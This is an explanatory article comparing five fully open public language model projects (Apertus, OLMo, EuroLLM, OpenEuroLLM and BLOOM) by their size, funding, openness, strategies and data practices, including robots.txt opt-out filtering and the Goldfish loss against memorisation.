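# Apertus compared with other fully open public language models: OLMo, EuroLLM, OpenEuroLLM and BLOOM

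## The five projects, their size and who pays for them

Apertus is a large language model that two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. They publish the training data, code and training recipe along with the model, which anyone may download, study, alter and run. Four other projects work or worked in much the same way: BLOOM, an international research collaboration from 2022; OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle; and two European projects, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM. Public money pays for most of this work, and the projects spend far less than frontier labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train today's most capable models.

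### Terms

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters, also called weights, are adjustable numbers that developers count in billions (B), so Apertus 70B has 70 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model processes trillions (T) of tokens, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason and keep to stated principles.

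Developers differ in how much of a model they release. Users can reach a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, only through the company's own service. Anyone can download the parameters (weights) of an open-weight model, but the developer may keep the training data and full recipe private. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data (or the means to rebuild it), code and recipe.

Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, also separates open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen from OLMo. But he treats openness as a spectrum. The chip maker NVIDIA, for example, releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. Outsiders learn far less about the data behind most open-weight models. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the technical report on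 the first Apertus, complain that developers often reveal little about their data beyond the number of tokens.

### From BLOOM to OpenEuroLLM

BLOOM was the first of the five. BigScience, a year-long workshop of about a thousand volunteer researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer near Paris. Companies owned nearly all the large language models of the time, and academics could not inspect them. BigScience wanted to give academics a model as big as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. BLOOM, with 176B parameters, is slightly bigger than GPT-3 and is still the largest model from any of the five projects. BigScience disbanded after the release and trained no successor, so by late 2026 BLOOM matters mostly as a precedent. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite it as one of the few earlier models released with more than its weights,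 and as an exception to the usual practice of training on a few major languages.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, released its first OLMo in early 2024. It builds OLMo so that researchers can trace a model's behaviour back to the data and decisions that produced it. The main generation is still *Olmo 3*, which Ai2 announced on 20 November 2025 in 7B and 32B versions. Ai2 trained the base models further into several variants, including a "Think" model that writes out its reasoning and an "Instruct" model for quick answers. Olmo 3.1 followed three weeks later. For its reasoning model, Ai2 resumed the last stage of post-training for another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

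Since then the institute has mostly worked on smaller models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November 2026, presents five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, meant for labs with little equipment. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on a single machine with eight GPUs. Ai2 listed no bigger Olmo among its releases between August and November 2026. In October, however, it published new training code for large "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so a bigger Olmo may follow.

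EuroLLM also dates from 2024. Its core is in Lisbon, at the translation company Unbabel and the university Instituto Superior Técnico, with partners that include the universities of Edinburgh, Paris-Saclay and Amsterdam. The team wanted a model that handles all 24 official languages of the European Union, which commercial developers had served unevenly, and added 11 others, such as Arabic, Chinese and Ukrainian. The models grew from 1.7B to 9B parameters in 2024 and to 22B, the current size, at the end of 2025. One blog post suggests that the project is not widely known. Hoeijmakers, who writes regularly about European AI, says in *EuroLLM* (2026) that he had barely noticed the project before November 2026, when he came across someone running the model on his own computer.

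OpenEuroLLM is separate from EuroLLM and much larger, although the two co-operate. LUMI's launch statement, *Open LLMs for transparent AI in Europe*, describes a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and the Finnish company AMD Silo AI co-leads it. Work began on 1 February 2025. The partners want a family of models that cover every official EU language and that European firms and public bodies can adapt to their needs.

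The partners spent most of the first year building a shared catalogue of training data and the software to train across several supercomputers. They also released small 2B models as reference points for choosing data. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), published in March, set out a plan for an 8B model "by next summer" and a larger one after it. In early December 2026, the partners instead released a 9B model, which OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* calls the consortium's first official model. They trained it on about 10T tokens, using 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna.

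Prelude is a base model that can't hold a conversation and has no safety training. The consortium promises a post-trained version within weeks. In *Prelude 9B*, Cornelißen (2026) warns German readers that anyone hoping for a European chat assistant will be disappointed for now. On its page, the project labels the model "experimental" and says it is only just beginning to train a 32B model. So 22 months after it started, OpenEuroLLM has not yet released the main models it was set up to build.

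### Apertus, versions 1.0 and 1.5

Apertus is Latin for "open". Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL lead the project with Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, as part of a national programme, the Swiss AI Initiative. The team objected that developers of existing open models showed too little regard for the rights of the people whose text they used and neglected most of the world's languages.

Apertus 1.0 came out in September 2025 in two sizes, 8B and 70B. The team trained both on 15T tokens, using up to 4,096 GPUs of the Alps supercomputer at once, and left out websites whose owners refuse AI crawlers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the 70B version as the first fully open model at that scale. About 40% of its pretraining text is in languages other than English, and the full corpus covers 1,811 languages. Post-training covered only 149 languages, so for most of the 1,811 the model was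 trained on some text but not on how to respond to users.

CSCS, ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It is not a new model built from nothing. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, explain that the team took the 1.0 models and carried on with their pretraining, for roughly another 4T tokens on the 8B and 2T on the 70B. That brings the totals to about 19T and 17T. The architecture stayed as it was, and most of the effort went into four additions:

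- **Images and audio.** The team converts pictures and recordings into tokens before training, using a dictionary of 131,072 codes for images and 4,096 for sound. The model's vocabulary roughly doubled as a result, to 266,440 entries. It learned first from images and recordings on their own, then from ones paired with text. It takes in all three but replies only in text.
- **Optional reasoning.** A user can ask the model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. This is a setting in the request, so nobody has to download a second model for it.
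- **A longer context window.** The window is the amount of text that a model can take in at once, and it grew fourfold, from 65,536 to 262,144 tokens.
- **Tools and instructions.** New rounds of post-training made the model better at following instructions and at calling outside software.

The team turned images and sound into tokens instead of attaching a separate vision or audio network to the language model, a common alternative that requires running the extra network throughout training. This let the team keep most of its text-training software and lose almost no speed. The first multimodal stage processed 5,474 tokens per second on each GPU, while comparable text-only runs processed 5,300 to 5,500.

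The team has also introduced Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models for weaker hardware. According to CSCS (2026), early users of the first version include the Canton of Ticino, which translates sensitive government documents with it, and the Basel news site Bajour, which has built a tool on it for searching years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Version 1.5 is the current release as of late 2026. The team plans regular updates "over the coming years", but the July announcement gives no date for the next one.

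### Size compared

The table takes the largest model that each project has released.

| Model | Builder | Pretraining tokens | Languages | Computer | Funders | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | BigScience | about 0.37T | 46 | Jean Zay, 384 GPUs | French state: computer time worth about €3 million | July 2022 |
| OLMo 3 32B | Ai2 | about 6T | mainly English | up to 1,024 GPUs | Allen philanthropy; $152 million award to Ai2 from the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA | November 2025 |
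| EuroLLM-22B | Unbabel, Instituto Superior Técnico and partners | about 4T | 35 | MareNostrum 5, Barcelona | EU grants and computer time | December 2025 |
| Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM) | Consortium of 20 | about 10T | 35 | Leonardo, 1,024 GPUs | €37.4 million project budget, €20.6 million of it from the EU; EU computer time | December 2026 |
| Apertus 70B | EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS | 15T, then 2T more for version 1.5 | 1,811 | Alps, up to 4,096 GPUs | Swiss public funds and computer time | September 2025; version 1.5 July 2026 |

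Counting both parameters and training tokens, Apertus 70B is the biggest effort of the five by a wide margin. BLOOM has far more parameters, but it was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, compared with more than 200 for Apertus 70B and about 1,100 for Prelude. Developers have learned since 2022 that a smaller model trained on far more text usually beats a bigger one trained on little, and it costs less to run.

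The language column hides differences too. OpenEuroLLM gives 80% of Prelude's training mix to English, mathematics and code, which leaves about 2T tokens for all the other languages together. The 40% in Apertus 1.0 comes to about 6T, though spread over many more languages. (OpenEuroLLM's two pages on Prelude disagree slightly on the count, with 35 languages on one and 36 on the other.)

### Who pays

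Budgets are hard to compare because governments support these projects with both money, mainly for salaries, and time on public supercomputers, which they count in GPU hours (one processor running for one hour).

OpenEuroLLM has the clearest accounts. AIwire (2025) reported that €20.6 million of its €37.4 million budget comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. Split evenly among 20 partners, the total budget would give each less than €2 million. In addition to this money, the project won 1.5 million GPU hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, in May 2025. In the same month, according to Unbabel's *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power* (2025), it shared with EuroLLM an award of 3 million hours on the Leonardo supercomputer. The two projects sought those hours to generate artificial training text in 40 European languages, many of which have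 too little real text. By December, OpenEuroLLM (2025) had announced more than 10 million further hours on four European machines. At an illustrative rental price of two dollars an hour, those 10 million hours would cost about as much as the EU grant. Even so, Hajič said in March 2026 that finding more computing power for the final models remained a serious difficulty.

EuroLLM also relies on European research grants and supercomputer time, but has far fewer partners. BLOOM relied on the French state for its supercomputer and on its volunteers' employers for nearly everything else.

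The cost of Apertus is harder to isolate. Public institutions built the model and one of them operates the supercomputer, so much of the cost is presumably university salaries and the running of a machine that serves Swiss science generally. Apertus has an advantage over OpenEuroLLM because the people who want to train the model belong to the same project as those who run the supercomputer. The Swiss AI Initiative also has a corporate partner, Swisscom, the national telecoms company, in which the Swiss state holds a majority.

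OLMo is only partly publicly funded. Ai2 is a private institute, funded for most of its history by Paul Allen's fortune. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and NVIDIA awarded it $152 million to build open models for scientists, which can process research papers and scientific data as well as ordinary text. NSF contributes $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million, so the public share of the award is slightly under half. The award runs for five years, or about $30 million a year, and GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI lands $152M from Nvidia and NSF* describes it as a mixture of funding and infrastructure. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that the GPU cluster the award pays for came online only in May 2026. Olmo 3 came out six months earlier, so it must have been trained on other machines.

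The private part of Ai2's income looks less certain than it did. The institute receives major funding from the Fund for Science and Technology, an Allen organisation, and GeekWire reported that all programmes planned for 2026 were fully funded. But GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* cites unnamed sources who said the fund would stop giving Ai2 a yearly sum and instead consider individual proposals, probably favouring practical applications over open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund responded that its strategies were still being developed. If the unnamed sources are right, new Olmo models will depend heavily on the NSF and NVIDIA award, which runs out around 2030.

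## Three views of what publicly built models can achieve

None of the five projects has built a model that matches the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and their developers mostly admit it. They disagree about how much that matters. Some think a public model can do its job without matching those models. Others think public institutions could catch up if they pooled their computers, data and staff. A third group, mostly outside the projects, would rather governments adapted the strong models that companies already give away.

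### Public models as infrastructure

Imanol Schlag, one of the three leads of Apertus, stated the first view in CSCS's announcement of version 1.5. He said Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". He wants it to be trustworthy, transparent AI that organisations large and small can build on. In slides for a talk, Schlag (2026) gave several reasons for building a Swiss model, including that transparency is a legal necessity and that researchers should be free to work on what matters locally, such as multilingual text and compliance.

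Oleg Lavrovsky, who runs the project's community work, answers disappointed users, some of whom called the first version "unusable", with a similar argument. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, he says the team never designed Apertus to rival ChatGPT. He describes it as a foundation that companies, institutions and researchers can adapt, not a finished product. SATW's *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss academy of engineering sciences, concedes that Apertus is far behind competitors with much bigger budgets, but counts the training of specialists as a benefit, since few students anywhere get to work on a modern language model.

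Antoine Bosselut of EPFL makes a political argument for a national model. He warns in Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* that the developers of ChatGPT or Claude could cut off Switzerland overnight, or decide to send users' data to the US government. On this view, a country needs its own model as basic infrastructure, even if foreign models are better.

Infrastructure also needs someone to run it. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that open AI models differ from open software because someone has to pay for the computers that run the model, for post-training and for oversight, and only a few actors can. Tan and colleagues want public institutions to provide these things too.

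The Public AI project tries to do this by running Apertus on a free website and offering a service for software developers. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan list the organisations that pooled computing power for it, including CSCS, AI Singapore and Australia's National Computational Infrastructure. They also list Amazon Web Services, so the public service still relies partly on an American company. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) invites other public institutions to join the project.

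The best-documented use of Apertus is the translation service in the canton of Ticino, which runs an adapted version of the model in-house. The cantonal migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in several languages. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Ticino firm that works extensively with Apertus, told Swissinfo that the office's needs are "almost the perfect embodiment of the model's strengths". His company often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's four national languages.

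But the Ticino case supports open weights more than *full* openness. The documents stay private because the canton runs the model itself, which it could do with any open-weight model. Two other uses depend more directly on published training data. AI Singapore built a version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says that researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model and how its developers trained it. EPFL researchers chose Apertus as one of the bases for MeditronFO, a framework for building fully open medical models. According to Netzwoche's *EPFL macht Apertus und Co. fit für das Gesundheitswesen* (2026), MeditronFO is meant to make AI in healthcare transparent and traceable.

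Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip says the agency has not used the model for clients because "it wasn't ready yet". He finds version 1.5 better but says its answers still too often depart from the sources they should be based on.

Apertus has been downloaded millions of times, but the download figures don't show how many people use it. A year after launch, it had passed four million downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Swissinfo put the figure above six million on 29 October 2026. A server that fetches the model each time it restarts can add to the count repeatedly, while a single copy can serve a whole cantonal administration. Many people presumably also download a new model, try it once and never use it again.

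Lavrovsky himself treats the downloads as a sign of worldwide interest in open AI. For actual use, he cites at least 70 deployments by outsiders that he knows of, and more than a hundred derivative versions. These figures don't show how many people rely on the model either. The Swiss company Proton has since added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, says this gives the researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use, a year after the first release.

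### Catching up by pooling resources

Schlag's own team also has a more competitive goal. In their report on version 1.5, Xu and colleagues write that fully open models are increasingly rare and "still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities", and that "Apertus exists to close this gap." Yet they also call language models infrastructure in the abstract. The goal is compatible with Schlag's position, because Schlag refuses to compete with private companies' closed models, while the team wants to catch up with models that anyone can download.

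Ai2 made a bolder claim in November 2025, when Ali Farhadi, then its chief executive, said in a statement quoted by GeekWire that "Olmo 3 proves that openness and performance can advance together." Nathan Lambert, then also at Ai2, wrote at the launch that fully open models had to be competitive to stay viable, and could not just copy what others had released six to 12 months before. As evidence, he cited the reasoning versions of Olmo 3, which scored within one or two points overall of Alibaba's Qwen3 models of similar size. But Alibaba had released those models seven months earlier, in April 2025.

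Several institutes working together might get closer than one can alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) makes the case for joint development by "bridge powers", a group of countries that excludes the United States and China. It says the computing power these countries have, plan or could soon obtain is probably enough to produce frontier models within a few years, but that staying at the frontier would probably take significantly more investment.

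According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers also come from or work in countries other than the two superpowers. This count includes people who were born in, say, Canada and now work in California, so governments would have to persuade some of the 87 to come home.

OpenEuroLLM is the largest attempt so far among the five projects to pool resources. It aims to produce open models in European languages for others to adapt, which is a more modest goal than reaching the frontier. OpenEuroLLM (2026) presents its first year of work as a step towards "regional AI sovereignty". In the same statement, its coordinator, Jan Hajič, acknowledged that building such a model within a large consortium is challenging.

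In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) argue that consortia of this type can't compete at all, because a competitor to OpenAI needs one product strategy, "not 20 separate research agendas". They propose a joint Public AI Company modelled on Airbus, which France and Germany set up with government money to compete with Boeing, and which Britain and Spain later joined.

In their plan, each country would nominate a company or public laboratory. The joint company would handle pretraining, share out computers and expertise, and sell access through a single service. The national members would adapt the models to their own languages and run them in local data centres. The authors advise starting with four laboratories. They want the company to build demand for existing open models first, then launch with a partner such as the Swiss AI Initiative or OpenEuroLLM, rather than begin by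 training a $2 billion frontier model.

Joshua Tan, who also helped write the paper on public infrastructure, goes further in his article with Jacob Taylor. In the version printed by the Taipei Times (2025), they call for an international laboratory that trains a family of base models and makes them freely available. The comparison with Airbus fits poorly here, because airlines pay for aircraft, whereas a company that gives its models away must earn its money from running them, while competing with every cloud provider that has downloaded the same files. *Airbus for AI* acknowledges this problem, noting that open source is "not a business model".

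The model builders have begun with smaller steps. Members of the Apertus, EuroLLM and Olmo teams were on the programme of a summit in Lausanne in February 2026, which opened with a talk from CERN on running a large international experiment. EPFL AI Center's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* records what participants thought was holding them back. Much of the important knowledge, such as data mixtures and failed experiments, circulates privately rather than in papers, so teams repeat each other's work. Universities reward publications, so the engineers who build training systems get little credit. Copyright and data laws also differ from country to country.

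Some participants suggested a "NATO of AI", in which independent projects would share computing power and technical standards without merging. Others thought that only a small, close-knit team could train a leading model. The organisers wanted the next summit to produce firmer recommendations for policymakers and funders. The Swiss AI Initiative held another summit, titled "Blueprints for Global Collaboration", on 30 September 2026. Judging by that title, the pooling of resources was still mostly at the planning stage.

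### Adapting what companies already give away

People who hold the third view doubt that better organisation would be enough. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* reports that the United States and China have more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and concludes that most states will never build or sustain frontier infrastructure alone. In Briefly's *Governments are spending billions on their own 'sovereign' AI technologies*, Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that building a language model from scratch is "quite a burden" unless you are a rich government or a big company.

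The consultancy BCG puts the argument most sharply: "You can nationalize the artifact, but not the capability". A government can pay for one training run and own the resulting model, but keeping it useful also requires a steady supply of chips, data, engineers and customers, which are mostly abroad. BCG's example is Matilda, a model from the Australian start-up Maincode, whose backers now accept that they need foreign suppliers and foreign training text to stay competitive. According to TechRadar's *Countries building national LLMs for AI sovereignty are doomed*, BCG would prefer governments to copy South Korea, which gives ordinary businesses vouchers to help them use AI.

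ICTworks, a website on technology in international development, recommends a cheaper way to build local models. Countries can fine-tune an existing open model, training it further on a smaller collection of their own texts, "without rebuilding everything from scratch". This has become more attractive as open models have improved. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only about four months behind the best closed ones.

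Many governments seem to agree. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counted the models behind national AI projects and found that Alibaba's Qwen, used in only one project before 2025, spread quickly that year. In Europe, by contrast, more projects trained models from scratch, including Apertus, OpenEuroLLM and Spain's ALIA.

Adaptation also has a weakness, because the company decides what to release. Alibaba published the finished 32B version of Qwen3 but withheld the base model, which is the version best suited to further training. Lambert thought this was probably for competitive reasons. Outsiders also cannot check what data such models were trained on. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

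Lambert accepts much of the third view's diagnosis in *Farewell Ai2*, a 2026 essay on his departure, published in his newsletter Interconnects. He describes Olmo as "obviously" far from the frontier, even compared with models of the same size. He also thinks that openly published post-training methods are about as far behind as they have ever been, and falling further. Only months earlier, he had celebrated near-parity with Qwen3.

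He still thinks the work mattered, largely for reasons other than rankings. He argues that Olmo is research infrastructure because Ai2 publishes every stage of training, which lets thousands of outsiders investigate questions its own staff would never reach. Graduate students at a leading university told him they were building on Olmo. He also worries about a world in which only companies understand the technology and the public has no independent scientists to ask.

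Lambert's post on the Olmo 3 launch gives a good example. Researchers had reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics when rewarded for correct answers, but some suspected that the test questions were already in the models' training data. Nobody outside Alibaba could check this, whereas anyone can search Olmo's training data. Fine-tuning an open-weight model, however good, would not have shown whether the suspicion was right, so on this point Lambert's argument holds even if the gap never closes.

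### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing public models with different rivals. Schlag has closed frontier models in mind when he declines to compete, the Apertus report compares its models with open-weight ones, and Taylor and Tan want to catch up with both GPT-5 and DeepSeek. For a government department, the relevant rival may be the best model it can legally run on its own machines for the task at hand. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) describes national strategies as usually mixed, with commercial models for routine work and more control where the stakes are high. On that account, a government need not adopt one view for all its work, but Apertus would have to beat a locally hosted Qwen at something the department needs.

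Another dispute is about data. Teo says that truly open developers are unlikely to use some data and that this lowers performance. Binaghi agrees that performance may be lower but calls the loss slight. The size of the loss matters most to the second view, because more computers and staff can make up for a small team but can't replace texts that a project has decided not to use. If rules about data account for much of the gap, pooling would leave much of it in place.

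It is also unclear how long public funders will keep paying. Even a model that isn't competing with others goes out of date, and the official roadmap schedules Apertus 2.0 for 2027. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Swissinfo reports Lavrovsky's admission that people argue about how the country allocates them. Some of the money could come from elsewhere. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes Current AI, an international partnership that is trying to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI and has built its first experimental chatbot on Apertus.

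Staff may be harder to keep than computers. Farhadi has gone to Microsoft, and Lambert, who wants to keep building open models, writes that he came very close to taking an industry job.

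## What each project publishes and which data it allows itself

These projects publish far more than their weights, so outsiders can study whether strict data rules hold public models back. Xu and colleagues divide full openness into five parts: weights, data, code, recipes (the settings and order of the training stages) and values (the principles the developers want the model to follow). The table leaves out OpenEuroLLM, whose Prelude 9B is still experimental.

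| Model | Weights and licence | Data | Code and recipe | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Base, final and intermediate versions; Apache 2.0, plus a use policy | List of all datasets, scripts to rebuild the corpus, post-training data | Training, data and evaluation code; detailed report | Charter of 11 articles |
| Olmo 3 | Base, final and intermediate versions; Apache 2.0 | The Dolma 3 corpus itself, post-training data | Training, data and evaluation code; detailed report | No comparable charter |
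| EuroLLM-22B | Base and final versions; Apache 2.0 | Multilingual web corpus, post-training data, names of other sources | Training and evaluation code; shorter report | No comparable charter |
| BLOOM | Final and intermediate versions; licence that forbids some uses | Part of the ROOTS corpus | Training and data code; detailed report | Ethical charter for the project |

### What the releases contain

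Checkpoints are copies of a model that developers save during training. Researchers can use them to find out when the model acquired a skill or an unwanted behavior. For Apertus 1.5 8B, the team offers the base model, the model after each main stage of post-training, and the finished model.

The Apertus team publishes a list of the public datasets it used for pretraining, with versions and licences, and the scripts that filter and combine them. It doesn't offer the whole corpus as one download. The list and scripts are enough to rebuild the text as long as the source datasets stay online. The images may be harder to recover, because the team downloaded many of them from their original web addresses, and some of those links will presumably die. Ai2 avoids this problem for Olmo by offering the corpus itself.

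EuroLLM has become more open over time. The team released the weights of its 9B model, a tool for rating the quality of web pages and a set of synthetic instructions, but not the web corpus. The releases listed in *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) include the multilingual web corpus, called EuroWeb, a new instruction set, and the code for pretraining and evaluation, but no intermediate checkpoints.

Apertus 1.5 has become slightly harder to get than most open models. Users have to accept a use policy and share their email address and username with the team before downloading the files from the model's Hugging Face page, swiss-ai's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*. The team supplies no filter to block personal data or copyrighted passages in the model's answers. When people ask it to remove such material, it tries to update its data filters, and it promises new weights at least twice a year. It can't change copies that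 people have already downloaded, so it needs their contact details to tell them to update.

BigScience released BLOOM under a Responsible AI License, which lets anyone use and share the model but forbids a list of uses, including medical advice and the production of information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum procedures. Anyone who shares the model must pass on these restrictions. Ticino's migration office, which translates personal papers with Apertus, would have to read the immigration clause carefully before choosing BLOOM.

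Apertus also stands out for its published values. Hernández-Cano and colleagues print the Swiss AI Charter in full. Under the charter, the model should put factual accuracy above style, refuse harmful requests and leave final decisions to humans. The charter also forbids any form of self-preservation or power-seeking. Some articles are recognisably Swiss in their preference for consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones, and careful steps over abrupt change.

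The team uses the charter in training and in the instructions it recommends for chatbots. In version 1.5, it added a "charter alignment" stage at the end of post-training for the 8B model but not for the 70B. Users can still train these principles away, as they can with any model whose weights they have. The charter therefore describes what the team intended, and users have to test whether their own copy behaves that way.

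The Apertus team also publishes documentation for the EU AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to summarise their training data and have a copyright policy. Apertus differs most from the other projects in its copyright policy.

### How Apertus selects its data

The Apertus team starts with publicly available datasets, uses no paywalled or otherwise closed sources, and reviews the datasets' licences. For version 1.5, it checked each dataset's origin, its declared licence and, where possible, the smaller collections inside it. The team rejected data limited to non-commercial or research use, as well as "share-alike" data, which requires people to release derived works on the same terms. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed paper on the first version, reports that the team also checked post-training collections for invalid relicensing,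 where someone repackages restricted data under a freer licence.

The licence review mostly covers datasets rather than the individual web pages in them, which usually have no open licence. So for most of the corpus, the site owner's main protection is the right to opt out.

Owners opt out through robots.txt, a small file that tells automated crawlers which parts of a site they may visit. Common Crawl, the web archive behind most open training corpora, obeys the file at the time of its visit. But a newspaper that let crawlers in during 2018 and shut them out in 2024 still has its old pages in the archive. The Apertus team removes those too, as follows:

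1. It ranked websites by the amount of text they contribute and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages.
2. It fetched each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. It looked for refusals aimed at any of eleven AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, or at all crawlers. A site that refuses only Huawei's crawler counts as having opted out.
4. It deleted the text of those sites from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

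This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. Text stayed in if its site had no robots.txt file, was offline, or was too small to make either list.

A cruder filter for personal data replaces email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with neutral markers. It doesn't detect names or home addresses, and the team didn't apply it to mathematics and code because it raised too many false alarms there. Another filter removes the 5% of documents that score highest for toxic content in each of nine languages.

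The wording of the opt-out rule can greatly change how much data remains. When Xu and colleagues added MINT-1T, a huge collection of web pages with their images, they applied the same rule as for text and excluded sites known to have refused, which removed roughly 2% of the images. They calculated that admitting only sites in their database of robots.txt files would have removed roughly 96%. Nearly all the difference comes from images on sites that nobody had checked.

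The team noted that it couldn't apply either rule to some other image collections, because those collections record only where an image file is stored, which may be a hosting service with no connection to the owner.

### The Goldfish loss

The filters leave in a lot of copyrighted text whose owners have not objected, and a model trained many times on the same passage may repeat it word for word. To prevent this, the Apertus team uses a method from *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024).

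Ordinary training counts the model's prediction at every position in a text. The Goldfish loss leaves some positions out of the calculation:

L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

P is the probability the model assigns to the actual token xᵢ. Gᵢ is 0 at a skipped position and 1 elsewhere, and |G| is the number of positions that aren't skipped. The model still receives the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them.

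Apertus skips 2% of tokens, so a 500-token passage has about ten skipped tokens. Suppose the model has seen the passage so often that it gives each of the other 490 tokens a probability of 99.9%, but has an even chance of guessing each skipped one. The chance that it reproduces the passage is 0.999⁴⁹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.06%. If no tokens were skipped, it would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The protection is weaker for predictable text. If the model guesses each skipped token correctly 95% of the time, the chance rises to about 37%.

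This works only if the program skips the same tokens every time the passage appears. If it chose at random each time, only one token in 2,500 would be skipped on both of the first two readings, so a 500-token passage would usually have no untrained tokens left after the second. Hans and colleagues therefore base the choice on the preceding text. The program uses a fixed rule, called a hash, to turn the tokens just before each position (50 of them in Apertus) into a number, and skips the position if the number falls in the lowest 2% of the range. The same 50 tokens always give the same result.

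To test the method, the team planted passages of out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg in the training data, some once and others up to 128 times. The team then gave the finished base models the beginning of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. The comparison used Rouge-L, which is the length of the longest series of tokens that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated texts score about 0.18, because common words line up by chance. Apertus 70B scored 0.178 on passages that were not in its training data and 0.188 on those that appeared there 128 times.

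*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares the Goldfish loss with ordinary training on 8B models built like Meta's Llama. After 128 exposures, the ordinary model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models trained with the Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. These test models saw only 83B tokens in total, whereas the repeated passages in Apertus's training were spread through trillions. That difference may explain part of Apertus's lower score, but there is no 70B Apertus with ordinary training to compare it with.

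The method failed on some famous texts. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these works with slightly different formatting. The Gutenberg versions have a line break about every 21 tokens, so any stretch of 50 tokens contains at least two. A copy with line breaks in other places produces different hashes and so different gaps, and the model can learn from one copy the tokens hidden in another.

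Those works are all out of copyright, but popular song lyrics and widely reprinted articles could be exposed in the same way. Copies also weaken the opt-out filter. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) searched a large English web corpus for documents that shared 50 consecutive words or word parts with New York Times articles. Removing every site that had opted out only cut the share of such documents from 0.354% to 0.267%, and many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished.

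### What the other projects train on

For Olmo 3, Ai2 collected a pool of about 9T tokens, called Dolma 3, and selected 6T for the main training run. The most distinctive part is a set of academic PDFs that Ai2 converted to plain text with its own software, which supplies 805B tokens, or 13.6% of the selection. *Dolma* (2024) describes the original corpus, a mixture of English web pages, academic papers, code, Wikipedia and out-of-copyright books. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that by April 2024, opt-outs covered 5–7% of the tokens in that corpus and two other big web collections. A filter like Apertus's would thus have removed about the same share of tokens from the first Dolma as it did from Apertus's own data.

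EuroLLM's team took its English web text from two public collections and its German, Spanish, French and Italian web text from another. It merged four more collections for the remaining languages. To improve translation, it added sentence pairs from 37 public sources, ranging from European Parliament debates and UN documents to the Bible and software manuals. *EuroLLM-22B* describes many quality filters, such as ones that remove pages of under 200 characters or pages with the dummy text "lorem ipsum", but the paper mentions no filter for opt-outs.

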